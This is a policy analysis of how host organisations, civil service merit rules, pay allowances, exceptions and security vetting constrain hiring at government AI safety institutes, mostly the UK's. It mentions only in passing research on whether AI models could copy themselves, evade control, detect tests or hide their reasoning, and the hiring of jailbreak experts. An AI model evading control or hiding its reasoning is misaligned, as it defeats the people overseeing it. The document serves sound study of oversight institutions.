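# Civil service hiring rules and pay scales as limits on staffing government AI safety institutes

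## How the choice of host organisation sets hiring rules and pay

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises the rest of government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies without regulatory powers. Their central activity is the safety evaluation, a set of tests of how a model behaves and whether it could help someone carry out, say, a cyberattack. South Korea opened a similar institute in November 2024. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models too, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out.

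The British AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before their makers release them, and researches questions such as whether a model could copy itself or evade control, according to its *About* page. This work needs people who can build and attack AI systems themselves. The US institute, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists software engineers, AI research scientists, cyber experts and structural biologists among the people it seeks. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page asks for experience with reinforcement learning and with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. AI companies hire from the same small group. Such candidates expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist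 recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), and few civil services hire anyone that fast.

All five governments placed their institute inside an existing organisation. The institute follows the employment rules of that organisation, its host.

| Body | Host organisation | Legal type of host | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Ministry | November 2023 |
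| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Federal standards agency | November 2023 (announced) |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Incorporated administrative agency | February 2024 |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Government-funded research institute | 27 November 2024 |
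| EU AI Office | European Commission | Executive body of the EU | Early 2024 |

The table simplifies some of these arrangements. Twelve ministries and five related organisations take part in the Japanese institute, but its secretariat sits in IPA, according to the institute's overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). IPA has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

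### What an institute inherits

The host organisation determines how an institute can legally appoint people. The British institute is part of DSIT, whose staff are civil servants, so it must normally run a fair and open competition for each post and needs the Civil Service Commission's agreement to do otherwise. Applicants to the Korean institute apply through ETRI's recruitment site. The US centre offers federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations. The route affects how long hiring takes and often how long the job lasts. UK appointments made without competition, for example, usually run for a fixed period.

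The host organisation also determines pay. Most public employers set a minimum and maximum salary for each grade, and the maximum is what matters for AI specialists. Some hosts have more flexibility on pay than others. NIST has its own pay system, and the UK's AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to civil service base pay. The institute's job advert *Research Director* gives the usual range for senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000, which is outside the civil service's standard framework for digital jobs.

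A headcount limit is separate from limits on pay. It caps the number of posts, or the total wage bill, whatever each person earns. An institute with generous pay and unspent funds still cannot hire a fortieth engineer if its limit is 39. American legislators treated funding and headcount as separate questions in June 2026, when a House committee took up a bill to put the US centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the centre's funding and another to remove a cap on its "critical technical experts".

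The host also decides which secondments the institute may accept. A seconded person works for the institute but remains employed by another organisation, often at that organisation's pay, so a secondment can bypass a low pay band. The Korean institute opened with eight people seconded from ETRI, and the British advert mentions secondments as a possibility.

Bringing in staff from AI companies can create conflicts of interest. A seconded tester could end up examining their own company's product, and a direct recruit may own shares in the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) calls the US federal rules on such conflicts a steep barrier for private-sector experts, many of whom hold stock options or restricted stock. Selling these holdings for a short government stint is unattractive, and restrictions on later work can last for years after the stint ends. These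 rules apply across the federal government, so they are not a drawback specific to NIST, and moving the US centre to another federal agency would not remove them.

### Why the rules exist

Merit rules can be obstacles to hiring, but governments adopted them to end a worse practice. For much of the nineteenth century, politicians in Britain and the United States gave public jobs to friends and supporters. In 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield, the US Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which brought competitive examinations into federal hiring. Open competition lets anyone apply and requires the employer to give reasons for its choice.

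If managers can set salaries freely, two people doing the same work may earn very different amounts because one bargained harder or got on better with the manager. A pay scale makes such gaps, including those between men and women, easier to see and challenge. It also restrains departments from bidding against one another with public money. This is a risk with AI specialists, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that US agencies could end up competing for the same limited pool.

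Protection from patronage matters especially for people who test AI models, because their findings may embarrass a powerful company or the government. ABC News reported in November 2026 that officials at the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared political influence over the centre's findings. Merit rules cannot prevent such pressure, but they do make it harder to fill an institute with people chosen for their loyalty. An institute exempt from all civil service rules would avoid the pay ceiling but lose that protection.

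The rules still have drawbacks, including for hiring on merit, which they exist to protect. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a concern that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make niche technical talent harder to spot. This is plausible, because the best evidence of a researcher's skill is often published work, which carries the researcher's name.

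In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute told the Civil Service Commission that it had to hire quickly and could not find the skills it needed across government. The Commission then piloted "class approvals", which replaced open competition with other safeguards for a small number of the institute's appointments. The roles and the hiring process had to meet set conditions, candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored the results. It also publishes the more senior exceptions. The Commission is describing its own success, so its account calls for some caution, but the case shows that an institute can get more flexible hiring rules without changing its host organisation.

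### Telling a placement effect from a budget effect

An institute may have too few technical staff, or staff without the right skills, because of the government's choice of host organisation and the host's hiring and pay rules. The cause may also be a small budget, which would leave the institute short-handed under any host.

A little notation helps. Let *H* be the number of technical posts the institute may fill, *B* the money it has each year for technical staff, and *c* the full yearly cost of one of them. Let *S* be the number of qualified people who would accept the pay on offer and could get through the permitted routes of appointment. The number of technical staff, *N*, is then roughly the smallest of three quantities:

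*N* = min(*H*, *B*/*c*, *S*)

If *B*/*c* is the smallest, the institute has run out of money, and better hiring rules alone will not add anyone. If *S* is the smallest, it has run out of people it can attract and appoint, and more money will not add staff until the rules change. If *H* is the smallest, the limit may come from the host or from elsewhere. For example, Congress would have set the cap in the American bill.

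The clearest sign that the choice of host organisation affects staffing is unfilled posts alongside unspent money. Checking for this requires the number of authorised posts, the number filled and the year-end underspend. Job adverts are a poor substitute. The AI Security Institute's job board showed eight listings in autumn 2026, but at least four only invited expressions of interest, which may not correspond to funded vacancies. Unspent money can also mislead if the legislature released it late or a government-wide hiring freeze was in force.

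Better evidence comes from a change in the hiring rules while the budget stays the same. If hiring then speeds up, the old rule was probably slowing it. Britain's class approvals changed the rules, but Araujo and colleagues describe the government increasing the institute's funding in the same period, so either change could explain any faster hiring after 2024. The Commission's account also doesn't give the number of appointments before and after the approvals.

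In June 2024, before South Korea's AI safety institute opened, the government allowed research institutes such as ETRI to spend their technology royalties on staff. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that this effectively removed the salary cap for researchers. But that November, the same newspaper's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* linked the new institute's shortage of people to its status as an ETRI affiliate. At the time, the institute planned to grow from eight staff to about 30.

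Almost two years later, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reported that six people were doing technical evaluations. This suggests that the salary cap was not the only obstacle, though it does not show that the institute shrank, because the figure leaves out other staff. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, but the rule permitted spending royalties without reserving any for AI safety.

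If budget is the constraint, hiring rises and falls with the appropriation while the rules stay the same, or the institute turns away good applicants because it has no posts for them. The United States may provide a fairly clean test. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, the House bill would authorise $20 million a year, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised that to $100 million. If funding grows under unchanged NIST rules and staff numbers grow with it, budget was the constraint. If posts stay empty despite the extra money, the more likely constraint is the rules, or the cap if it survives.

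Rejected applicants are harder to count, and counting them would still miss people who see the salary and never apply, since they do not appear in any recruitment record.

Differences in skill complicate all of these tests. An institute with a low pay band may fill all its posts and spend its whole budget by hiring less experienced people, and still be unable to do its work. Headcounts miss this kind of gap, so it is also necessary to look at who was hired. The risk is especially high at hosts without technical managers because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, government hiring managers often lack the knowledge to judge specialists.

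### Why the two causes are entangled

Higher pay makes more people willing to join an institute, but the institute can afford fewer of them. In an advert on IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer* page, the British institute offered a package starting at £85,000 at one level, made up of a base salary of £42,495 and a technical allowance. Leaving aside pensions and other costs, £1 million pays for 23 engineers at the base salary or 11 at £85,000. So an institute that wins an exemption from its host's pay ceiling may soon run short of money, and an outsider who arrives at that point will see a budget problem. The institute may still be better off if the 23 engineers would not have applied at the base salary.

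The host also affects how much money there is. ABC News reports an argument that bringing the US centre closer to the White House could win it more prominence and perhaps more funding. ETRI can draw on royalties, which a ministry could not. The British institute lists both £66 million a year and the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources. In such cases the host may have brought in the money, or a government that cares a great deal about AI risk may have both chosen a powerful host and funded the institute generously.

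This makes international rankings weak evidence. Edaily's headline compares Britain's 200 evaluation staff with 34 in the United States and six in Korea, but the article adds that Korea's budget and computing power are also far below those of Britain, the United States and Japan. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) covers the same Korean figure in connection with Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly's science committee, and includes a call for more evaluation capacity in general.

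Whether the comparison between Britain and the United States supports the budget explanation depends on the count of British staff. On Edaily's numbers, the US centre has about a sixth of the British evaluation staff, and ABC News puts its budget at about an eighth of the British one. Staff would then be roughly proportional to budget, even though the two hosts are very different. But the British institute's own page lists only "100+ technical staff". On that count, the American share of staff is closer to a third, well above its share of the budget.

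## United Kingdom: paying technical staff inside a ministry

The two British staff counts describe different groups. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, gives a total of about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. DSIT (2026), its annual report and accounts for the year to March, also puts the technical staff at just over 100. Edaily's figure of 200 British evaluators therefore appears to cover the institute's whole workforce, including policy and operations staff, and about 100 is the fairer figure to compare with the US centre. Another advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed in early April 2026 and still used the old name, AI Safety Institute, gives a total of around 250. The two totals are only about two months apart, and they may differ because one includes secondees and contractors or because the institute shrank that spring.

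By any of these counts, the ministry has hired an unusually large number of people who could work at an AI company. Pay at normal civil service grades would not have been enough to attract them, so the institute relies on its technical allowance.

### Base pay and the technical allowance

The base salary is close to what other civil servants at a similar grade earn, and the allowance raises the total above the maximum for that grade. The AI Security Institute tells candidates on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that the allowance is part of their normal pay and that they can spend it however they like.

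Two adverts from August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, give the same scale:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Allowance as share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | 63–88% |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | 79–101% |
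| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 94% |

Allowances of this size are rare elsewhere in the department. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that staff in ministers' private offices could receive allowances of up to 18% of base salary (Murray, 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion from one to the other changes only the allowance.

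Few recruits are likely to be offered £145,000. The AI Security Institute listed its whole pay scale in the advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, but expected to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates. The realistic offer is £85,000 to £95,000. The job is to study whether AI models can detect tests or hide their reasoning, and scientists need hands-on research experience with large language models.

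The pay scale also covers jobs other than research. A technical programme manager at the AI Security Institute plans other people's research and removes obstacles to it, but does not have to be a machine learning researcher. The full scale still applies, with the same justification as for the research jobs, that the post needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

### The government's standard digital pay framework

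All these posts sit outside the Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework, which other departments use to pay software engineers, data scientists and similar staff. The framework also adds an allowance to base pay, but a much smaller one. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* explains how one large department applies the framework in 2026–27.

After passing the interview and accepting a provisional offer, a candidate has ten working days to assess themselves against six skills named in the job advert, with evidence for each. The department then takes up to ten more working days to decide on a proficiency level, which determines the allowance. Recruits from outside the civil service always start at the bottom of the pay band, and they accept the offer before knowing their total pay, which cannot exceed a maximum for the grade. The department reviews the allowance every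 year and may reduce or withdraw it.

The institute does not publish equivalents between its levels and civil service grades, but the base salaries allow a rough match:

| Home Office grade | Minimum base outside London | Maximum total pay | Institute level with nearest base | Total pay at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Executive Officer | £49,850 | £57,400 | Level 4 (£47,355) | £85,000–95,000 |
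| Grade 7 | £62,732 | £80,400 | Level 5 (£61,620) | £105,000–115,000 |
| Grade 6 | £76,879 | £95,600 | Levels 6 and 7 (£74,605) | £125,000–145,000 |

In every row, the institute's base pay is slightly lower than the Home Office's, so its higher total pay comes entirely from the allowance. With the allowance, the institute pays at least £24,600 more than the Home Office maximum, and £49,400 more at Level 7.

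The Home Office could in principle pay a technologist £95,000, but only at Grade 6. The exemption lets the institute pay that much to someone whose base salary is two grades lower. This suits research, where a talented 27-year-old may deserve high pay but not want to manage a large team. At Levels 6 and 7, the exemption also allows total pay higher than the Home Office can offer at any grade on its list.

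The government has reason to keep the exemption narrow, because giving all digital and data staff the institute's rates would cost a great deal. According to DSIT, these staff made up 5.2% of the civil service in March 2025, and the government wants them to make up 10% by 2030. Other teams will also complain if their ministry pays one team double.

### The base rose and the total did not

The institute raised base pay twice in 2026, and total pay stood still both times. The oldest of the three scales appears in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, online by October 2025. The institute was still using its figures in April 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI*. New figures had arrived by June and newer ones by August. Level 7 shows the pattern most simply, since it has a single total:

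| Date of advert | Base | Allowance | Total cash pay | Employer pension contribution | Cash plus pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | £19,923 | £164,923 |
| June 2026 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | £20,721 | £165,721 |
| August 2026 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

The first increase was 4% of base pay at every level, which looks like a general pay award. The second was larger at lower levels, with about 7% at Levels 3 and 4 and 4.3% at the top. Each time, the institute cut the allowance by the same amount as it raised base pay. For a Level 7 specialist, this moved £5,835 from the allowance to base pay between October and August.

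The specialist gains only through the pension. The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance, so the higher base adds £1,690 a year to the employer's contribution. If the whole £145,000 were pensionable, the employer would contribute £42,007, almost twice the actual £21,613. Employees also contribute from their base salary, so a scheme member's take-home pay falls slightly when the base rises but total pay does not.

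Recruiters' own systems can produce errors in the employer pension contribution. The standard benefits text in the April advert gives it as £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000. It should be calculated on the base salary alone, which would make it £12,311.

If prices rise by 3% a year, an unchanged £145,000 buys in August 2026 what about £141,500 bought in October 2025, a real-terms cut of 2.4%. The larger pension contribution offsets roughly a third of that loss.

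The technology news site The Stack described a post at what was then the AI Safety Institute with a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The total, £105,000 to £135,000, matches the range that Levels 5 and 6 cover today. The institute took its present name in February 2025, so by August 2026 these totals had probably stood for at least 18 months. At 3% inflation, they would have lost at least 4% of their value in that time.

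### Who approves the pay

The institute's adverts do not name the body that granted the exemption. A department generally sets pay for its staff below the senior civil service, within limits that the Cabinet Office issues each year. It needs agreement from ministers at the centre of government, including Treasury ministers, to exceed those limits. An allowance worth 94% of base salary would hardly fit within them, so DSIT very probably needed that agreement. The AI Safety Institute also tells candidates for deputy director that they will have to handle "Treasury processes and central HR frameworks", which is consistent with DSIT not having the final say.

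Pay for senior civil servants follows a separate process, in which an independent panel, the Senior Salaries Review Body, makes recommendations to the prime minister. According to DSIT, the panel considers the economy, regional differences in the labour market and what departments can afford. Under Treasury guidance from 2018, individual salaries of £150,000 or more also needed approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending.

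The institute's top technical package is £5,000 below that threshold. This may be a coincidence, but the threshold would explain why the top figure has stayed fixed while base pay has changed. If that is the reason, the Treasury sets the real ceiling on British technical pay, and moving the institute to another ministry would not remove it.

### Directors, specialists and the pay lead

The June advert for a director offers £100,000 to £162,500. The director runs the institute jointly with a chief research officer, advises ministers and deals with the national security agencies. An advert for a deputy director for talent and operations offers £81,000 to £117,800. Neither advert mentions a technical allowance. A Level 7 specialist earns £45,000 more than the bottom of the director's range and £27,200 more than the top of the deputy director's.

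The specialist also earns more than the official two levels above. Ollie Ilott, the interim director general whose group included the institute, had a full-year salary of £135,000 to £140,000 in 2025–26, according to DSIT.

Pensions offset part of this pay difference. The director's whole salary counts towards the employer contribution, so a director on about £129,000 receives as much in combined salary and pension contributions as a Level 7 specialist on £145,000. On the same basis, Ilott's package was worth more than the specialist's. But a candidate from an AI company, who may stay for two years and care little about a British public pension, will mostly consider the cash pay.

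DSIT can pay a scientist more than £145,000 if the post is senior enough. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, earned between £205,000 and £210,000 in 2025–26, more than the department's top official. The ceiling on pay for the institute's specialists comes from their pay scale rather than from a department-wide limit.

The institute's managers clearly still see pay as a problem. In 2026 the institute (AISI) advertised for a Pay and Reward Lead to work on the technical allowance, retention and individual senior pay cases. It described these as top priorities for its director and its technology chief, and wanted the new hire to develop "non-standard reward approaches". One measure of success in the job is more clarity and momentum on senior pay and the technical allowance.

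The post pays £44,620. In June 2026 a Level 4 engineer had a slightly lower base salary, £44,195, but earned at least £85,000 in total before tax. The person responsible for fixing the institute's pay therefore earns about half as much as a mid-level engineer. Adverts like this show what managers worry about but are weak evidence of how many people have left. Still, this one suggests that the allowance did not solve the pay problem.

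Jade Leung, the institute's technology chief until September 2026, gave a more positive view in the Civil Service Commission's account of its class approvals, saying the new process had let the institute compete successfully for sought-after specialists. Both views can be true, because a faster process helps recruit people, while the pay lead's job is largely about keeping them.

### What the budget could afford

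DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. If all of its roughly 100 technical staff were at Level 7, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year before employers' National Insurance, a little over a quarter of the average annual budget. If they were all at the top of Level 4, they would cost £10.9 million.

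The rest of the money has to cover another 100 or more staff, computing power and grants to outside researchers. But a rise of £20,000 for each of 100 technical staff would cost £2 million a year, or about 3% of the budget. An institute that considers pay a top priority could surely find that sum if it were free to spend it on salaries. So *B*/*c*, as defined earlier, is not what keeps British technical pay at £145,000.

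In October 2026, ahead of its annual budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, half as much again as the four-year sum, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money lets the institute hire more people at existing pay rates but does not raise those rates.

A defender of the ceiling could reply that if the institute paid more, every other team with scarce skills would cite the new rate, and the Treasury would face a cost across government far above £2 million. That is a fair argument for the ceiling, but anyone who makes it accepts that a rule, rather than the institute's own budget, holds pay down.

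### Turnover, vacancies and unspent money

It is harder to establish whether low pay drives people out. DSIT reports that 12.8% of its core staff left the department in 2025–26, down from 13.6% a year earlier. About half of the leavers, 6.3% of staff, left the civil service altogether. That rate is unremarkable, since 7.1% of all civil servants left in 2024–25.

The institute is too small for its departures to show up in the department's turnover figures. The core department had 3,648 staff in March 2026. Even if 60 of the institute's 200 people had quit in one year, a rate of 30%, they would have accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of the department's turnover.

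DSIT's figures on unspent money also do not show whether technical posts are vacant. The department underspent its AI Group's capital budget by £21.3 million in 2025–26 and attributes this to a supercomputer project. The larger underspends it lists on day-to-day programmes were at other bodies, such as the Government Digital Service and the regulator Ofcom. Leaving ten Level 7 posts empty for a year would save about £1.7 million, too little to notice in the accounts of a department that spends £15.5 billion.

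During the year, DSIT's managers raised the likelihood of failing to build enough digital skills, one of the department's principal risks, from "possible" to "likely", but lowered the expected impact. The risk covers digital staff throughout the department and its work across government, so the change is weak evidence about AI researchers.

In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page listed no open technical roles. An institute with dozens of funded posts it could not fill would normally advertise them. The institute may have been between hiring rounds, still planning how to use the October money, or at a headcount limit.

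Turnover is easier to see among senior staff. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute named Adam Beaumont as interim director, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. By November the careers page called Irving the former chief scientist. Leung became vice-chair in September and took on a second role advising the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 already list Henry de Zoete as an adviser on investment and AI.

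None of this shows that anyone left because of pay. Leung moved to a more senior role, Beaumont was interim, and Irving may have left for many reasons. GovInsider reports other frustrations that a higher allowance would not fix. Promotion structures are rigid, and security clearance is slow and hard to get for people who have not lived in Britain for long, which can keep foreign experts out of classified discussions. Under the August advert, applicants normally need five years' residence, which many of the world's AI researchers do not have.

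## United Kingdom: recruiting without open competition

An engineer who accepts the institute's pay must still go through civil service recruitment. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose staff on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) defines these terms. Merit means appointing the best available person, rather than anyone who could do the job. Fair means assessing every candidate objectively and in the same way. Open means advertising the job publicly.

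A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates, and the department must offer the job to the highest-ranked one first. The department needs the Commission's agreement to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary. A manager can encourage a promising researcher to apply but cannot offer her the job directly.

An appointment that breaks these rules can be void. In 2017 an appeal tribunal treated the contracts of a group of prison teachers as void because the prison service had hired them without open competition, according to the barristers' chambers Old Square Chambers.

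Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act* (2010) allows the Civil Service Commission to make exceptions to open competition where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten. Three could cover an AI researcher from outside government: a temporary appointment to meet an urgent or short-term need, a secondment, and an appointment for highly specialist skills. Each lasts up to two years.

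Departments can usually apply these exceptions themselves, but the Commission must approve each case in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for a director (Pay Band 2). In 2024 Kate Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, gave that minimum as £97,000 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.

This threshold was awkward for the institute because its technical allowance takes a Level 5 engineer's pay to at least £105,000. An engineer who manages nobody can therefore need the same approval as a director. Higher pay meant that more of the institute's hires needed individual clearance.

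### What the institute negotiated from 2024

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute was advertising for research engineers and team leaders on Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site. Civil service hiring usually takes far longer than the week or so that the institute's candidates expected. Gould (2024), answering a parliamentary question for the Cabinet Office in *Civil Servants*, gave median hiring times for 17 Whitehall departments that spring. The medians ranged from 25 to 69 days for grades up to Grade 6, and from 20 to 70 days for deputy directors and directors.

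Later in 2024, DSIT cited urgency and scarce skills, and the Civil Service Commission responded with class approvals. Under an ordinary exception at this level, the department finds a person, writes a case for appointing them and waits for an answer. Under a class approval, the Commission approves a set number of appointments of a certain type before the department has found candidates. The department can then make an offer as soon as it finds someone who meets the conditions.

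DSIT reported regularly on how it used the first few approvals. The Commission expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance once it was satisfied that the department was meeting the conditions, including the required interviews. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Commission's account does not include the size of either allowance.

The AI Security Institute's own hiring process takes more than a week. The institute tells technical candidates to expect one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Its August 2026 advert lists six stages from application to final interview, followed by security clearance. The institute promises in the advert to review applications as they arrive, so early applicants don't have to wait for a closing date. Class approvals remove the wait for the Commission's decision, but the interviews that justify those approvals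 also take time.

### Numbers, time limits and expiry

The published figures on exception appointments are patchy. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request counted 13 in July 2024 and three in August, and called this number typical. It said many recent appointments were of technical staff for the institute. DSIT's second *Response* (2024) lists 15 appointments between 4 July and 19 August, although its text gives the total as 14. Five were technical staff at the institute, four of them Senior Executive Officers and one a Grade 7. At that rate the institute would make about 40 such appointments a year, but six weeks is a short period on which to base an estimate.

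Records are better from 2025 onward. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the institute appointed, with notification dates from April to October that year. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several engineers and a chief information security officer. The total is probably higher, because the list omits people whose names are confidential and everyone paid below Pay Band 2.

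Those 15 people make up almost half of the 33 on the list. The other 18 were secondees, most of them lawyers who joined the competition regulator for five to eight months. The institute was the only body on the list that used a class approval to employ people directly, and it appointed each of them for 24 months, the longest period normally allowed.

Exceptions are much less common in the rest of government. Departments made 4,498 of their 60,544 appointments (about 7%) by exception in 2024–25, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2025).

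The institute's 15 appointments will start to expire around April 2027, counting from the notification dates. After two years, an engineer can win a post through open competition, or the institute can ask the Commission for an extension. Otherwise the engineer has to leave. DSIT cannot make the job permanent, because the rules allow that only for temporary staff in the two most junior grades.

The Commission usually agrees to extensions. In 2024–25 it received 49 requests to extend appointments at this pay level, granted 41 in full and six in part, and refused two. Most of these requests were for secondees, so they are an imperfect guide to whether the institute's engineers will get extensions. An engineer deciding whether to leave a permanent job still has to consider that risk.

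The two-year limit also makes the institute's turnover harder to interpret. Some people will leave because their terms have ended, and outsiders will struggle to distinguish them from people who left for better pay.

### Openness and personal networks

An employer that can skip open competition may end up hiring people its staff already know. The AI Safety Institute faces this risk because it has a specialist team that approaches people at AI companies and start-ups. It also expects the head of that team to oversee its presence at conferences and "in the AI safety community". This is a sensible way to find rare skills, but it favours people who are already well connected. Several demanding interviews can show that a candidate is very good, but not whether a stranger would have been better, and the legal test of merit depends on that comparison.

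After a number of appointments attracted attention in the summer of 2024, the Civil Service Commission examined 550 appointments by exception that departments had made under their own authority in July and August. The Commission was largely satisfied with the process. But its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) found that some departments had not properly explained why they could not run a competition, or why they had chosen that particular person. Others had asked for the full two years without giving a reason. The review relied on the departments' own returns.

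The Commission responds to such concerns by pointing to its safeguards. Class approvals are rare and come with conditions, DSIT reports each appointee, and the Commission publishes the names of those at Pay Band 2 and above. Appointees have the same duty of impartiality as other civil servants. The Commission can also shorten an appointment or reject the case for it.

Publication is a limited safeguard because it comes after the appointment and would not cover a Level 4 engineer on £95,000. When DSIT disclosed its exceptions in 2024, it withheld the names of everyone below the senior civil service and gave only generic job titles.

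A better defence is that the institute advertises many technical jobs on a public website. When an exception follows a public advert, people unknown to the institute have at least had the chance to apply. The Commission could settle much of the argument by publishing, for each class approval, how many appointees answered an advert and how many were approached.

### Nationality, visas and security vetting

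The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and can sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, an American, leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, which admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and many Europeans with settled status, but generally exclude newly arrived Americans.

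The adverts are less consistent than the careers page. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, a technical advert from April 2026, applies the usual nationality rules and rules out visa sponsorship. So does its *Head of Core Technology*, for a £135,000 job leading about 15 software engineers. Both describe a fair and open competition. The August advert is open to people of any nationality and does not mention open competition. This suggests that the institute's freedom to hire foreigners depends on how it runs each campaign, not just on whether the job title is technical.

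The institute could lose good candidates because of this difference. An American researcher who saw only the April advert would reasonably conclude that she could not apply.

Vetting rules are harder to relax. According to the careers page, the two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, but the August advert lists five years for the higher of the two, Security Check. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years.

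For some management posts, the clearance requirement also excludes some British candidates. When hiring its deputy director for talent and operations, the institute would consider only people who already held Security Check clearance. Few people in the private sector have this clearance, although the advert was also addressed to candidates from outside government.

### Loans, secondments and conflicts of interest

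Civil servants can join the AI Security Institute on loan from another department. Their home department must agree before they apply, and the two departments settle the terms, including the grade the person will return to. The institute's advert *Delivery Manager* offers a non-technical job, paid £54,415 to £64,995, on loan or for a fixed term of 24 months. Loans suit non-technical jobs like this one, but they bring in few AI researchers because other departments have few to lend.

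The Commission's 2024 review describes a department whose pay ceiling kept it from matching industry salaries for a systems engineer who could run untrusted code safely, so it took one on secondment. The Commission must still approve a secondment if the secondee's salary is above the Pay Band 2 minimum, even when the home employer pays all of it.

None of the institute's 15 published appointments was a secondment. Conflicts of interest may be part of the reason, because someone seconded from an AI company is still employed by it. A temporary appointment ends that employment, but the institute then has to pay the whole salary. Conflicts of interest are less of a problem with academics.

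Shareholdings remain a problem. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". The New York Times puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and a possible $900 billion by mid-2026. New share issues would have diluted his holding, but he still gave up a great deal of money.

Hogarth could afford to sell his shares, but a 28-year-old engineer whose shares are most of her savings might decide not to. As the employer, the department is responsible for checking for conflicts of interest and dealing with them. It could keep her away from her former company's models instead of asking her to sell, but the institute tests only a handful of leading developers, so this would remove a good part of her job.

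Staff also face rules on the jobs they take after leaving. DSIT set conditions on the outside work of David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, when he left at the end of 2025. Similar restrictions could deter someone who plans to spend two years at the institute and then return to an AI company. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission recommended modernising these rules for senior officials, in a review requested by ministers.

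### What depended on the prime minister

Any ministry could obtain most of these flexibilities. All departments can make temporary appointments and accept secondments and loans. The *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* allows foreigners to hold civil posts in certain circumstances and is probably what lets the institute hire them. The AI Security Institute's *People Operations Lead* advert describes an in-house HR team that handles visas, loans and departures, and another ministry could set up a similar team if it had the money.

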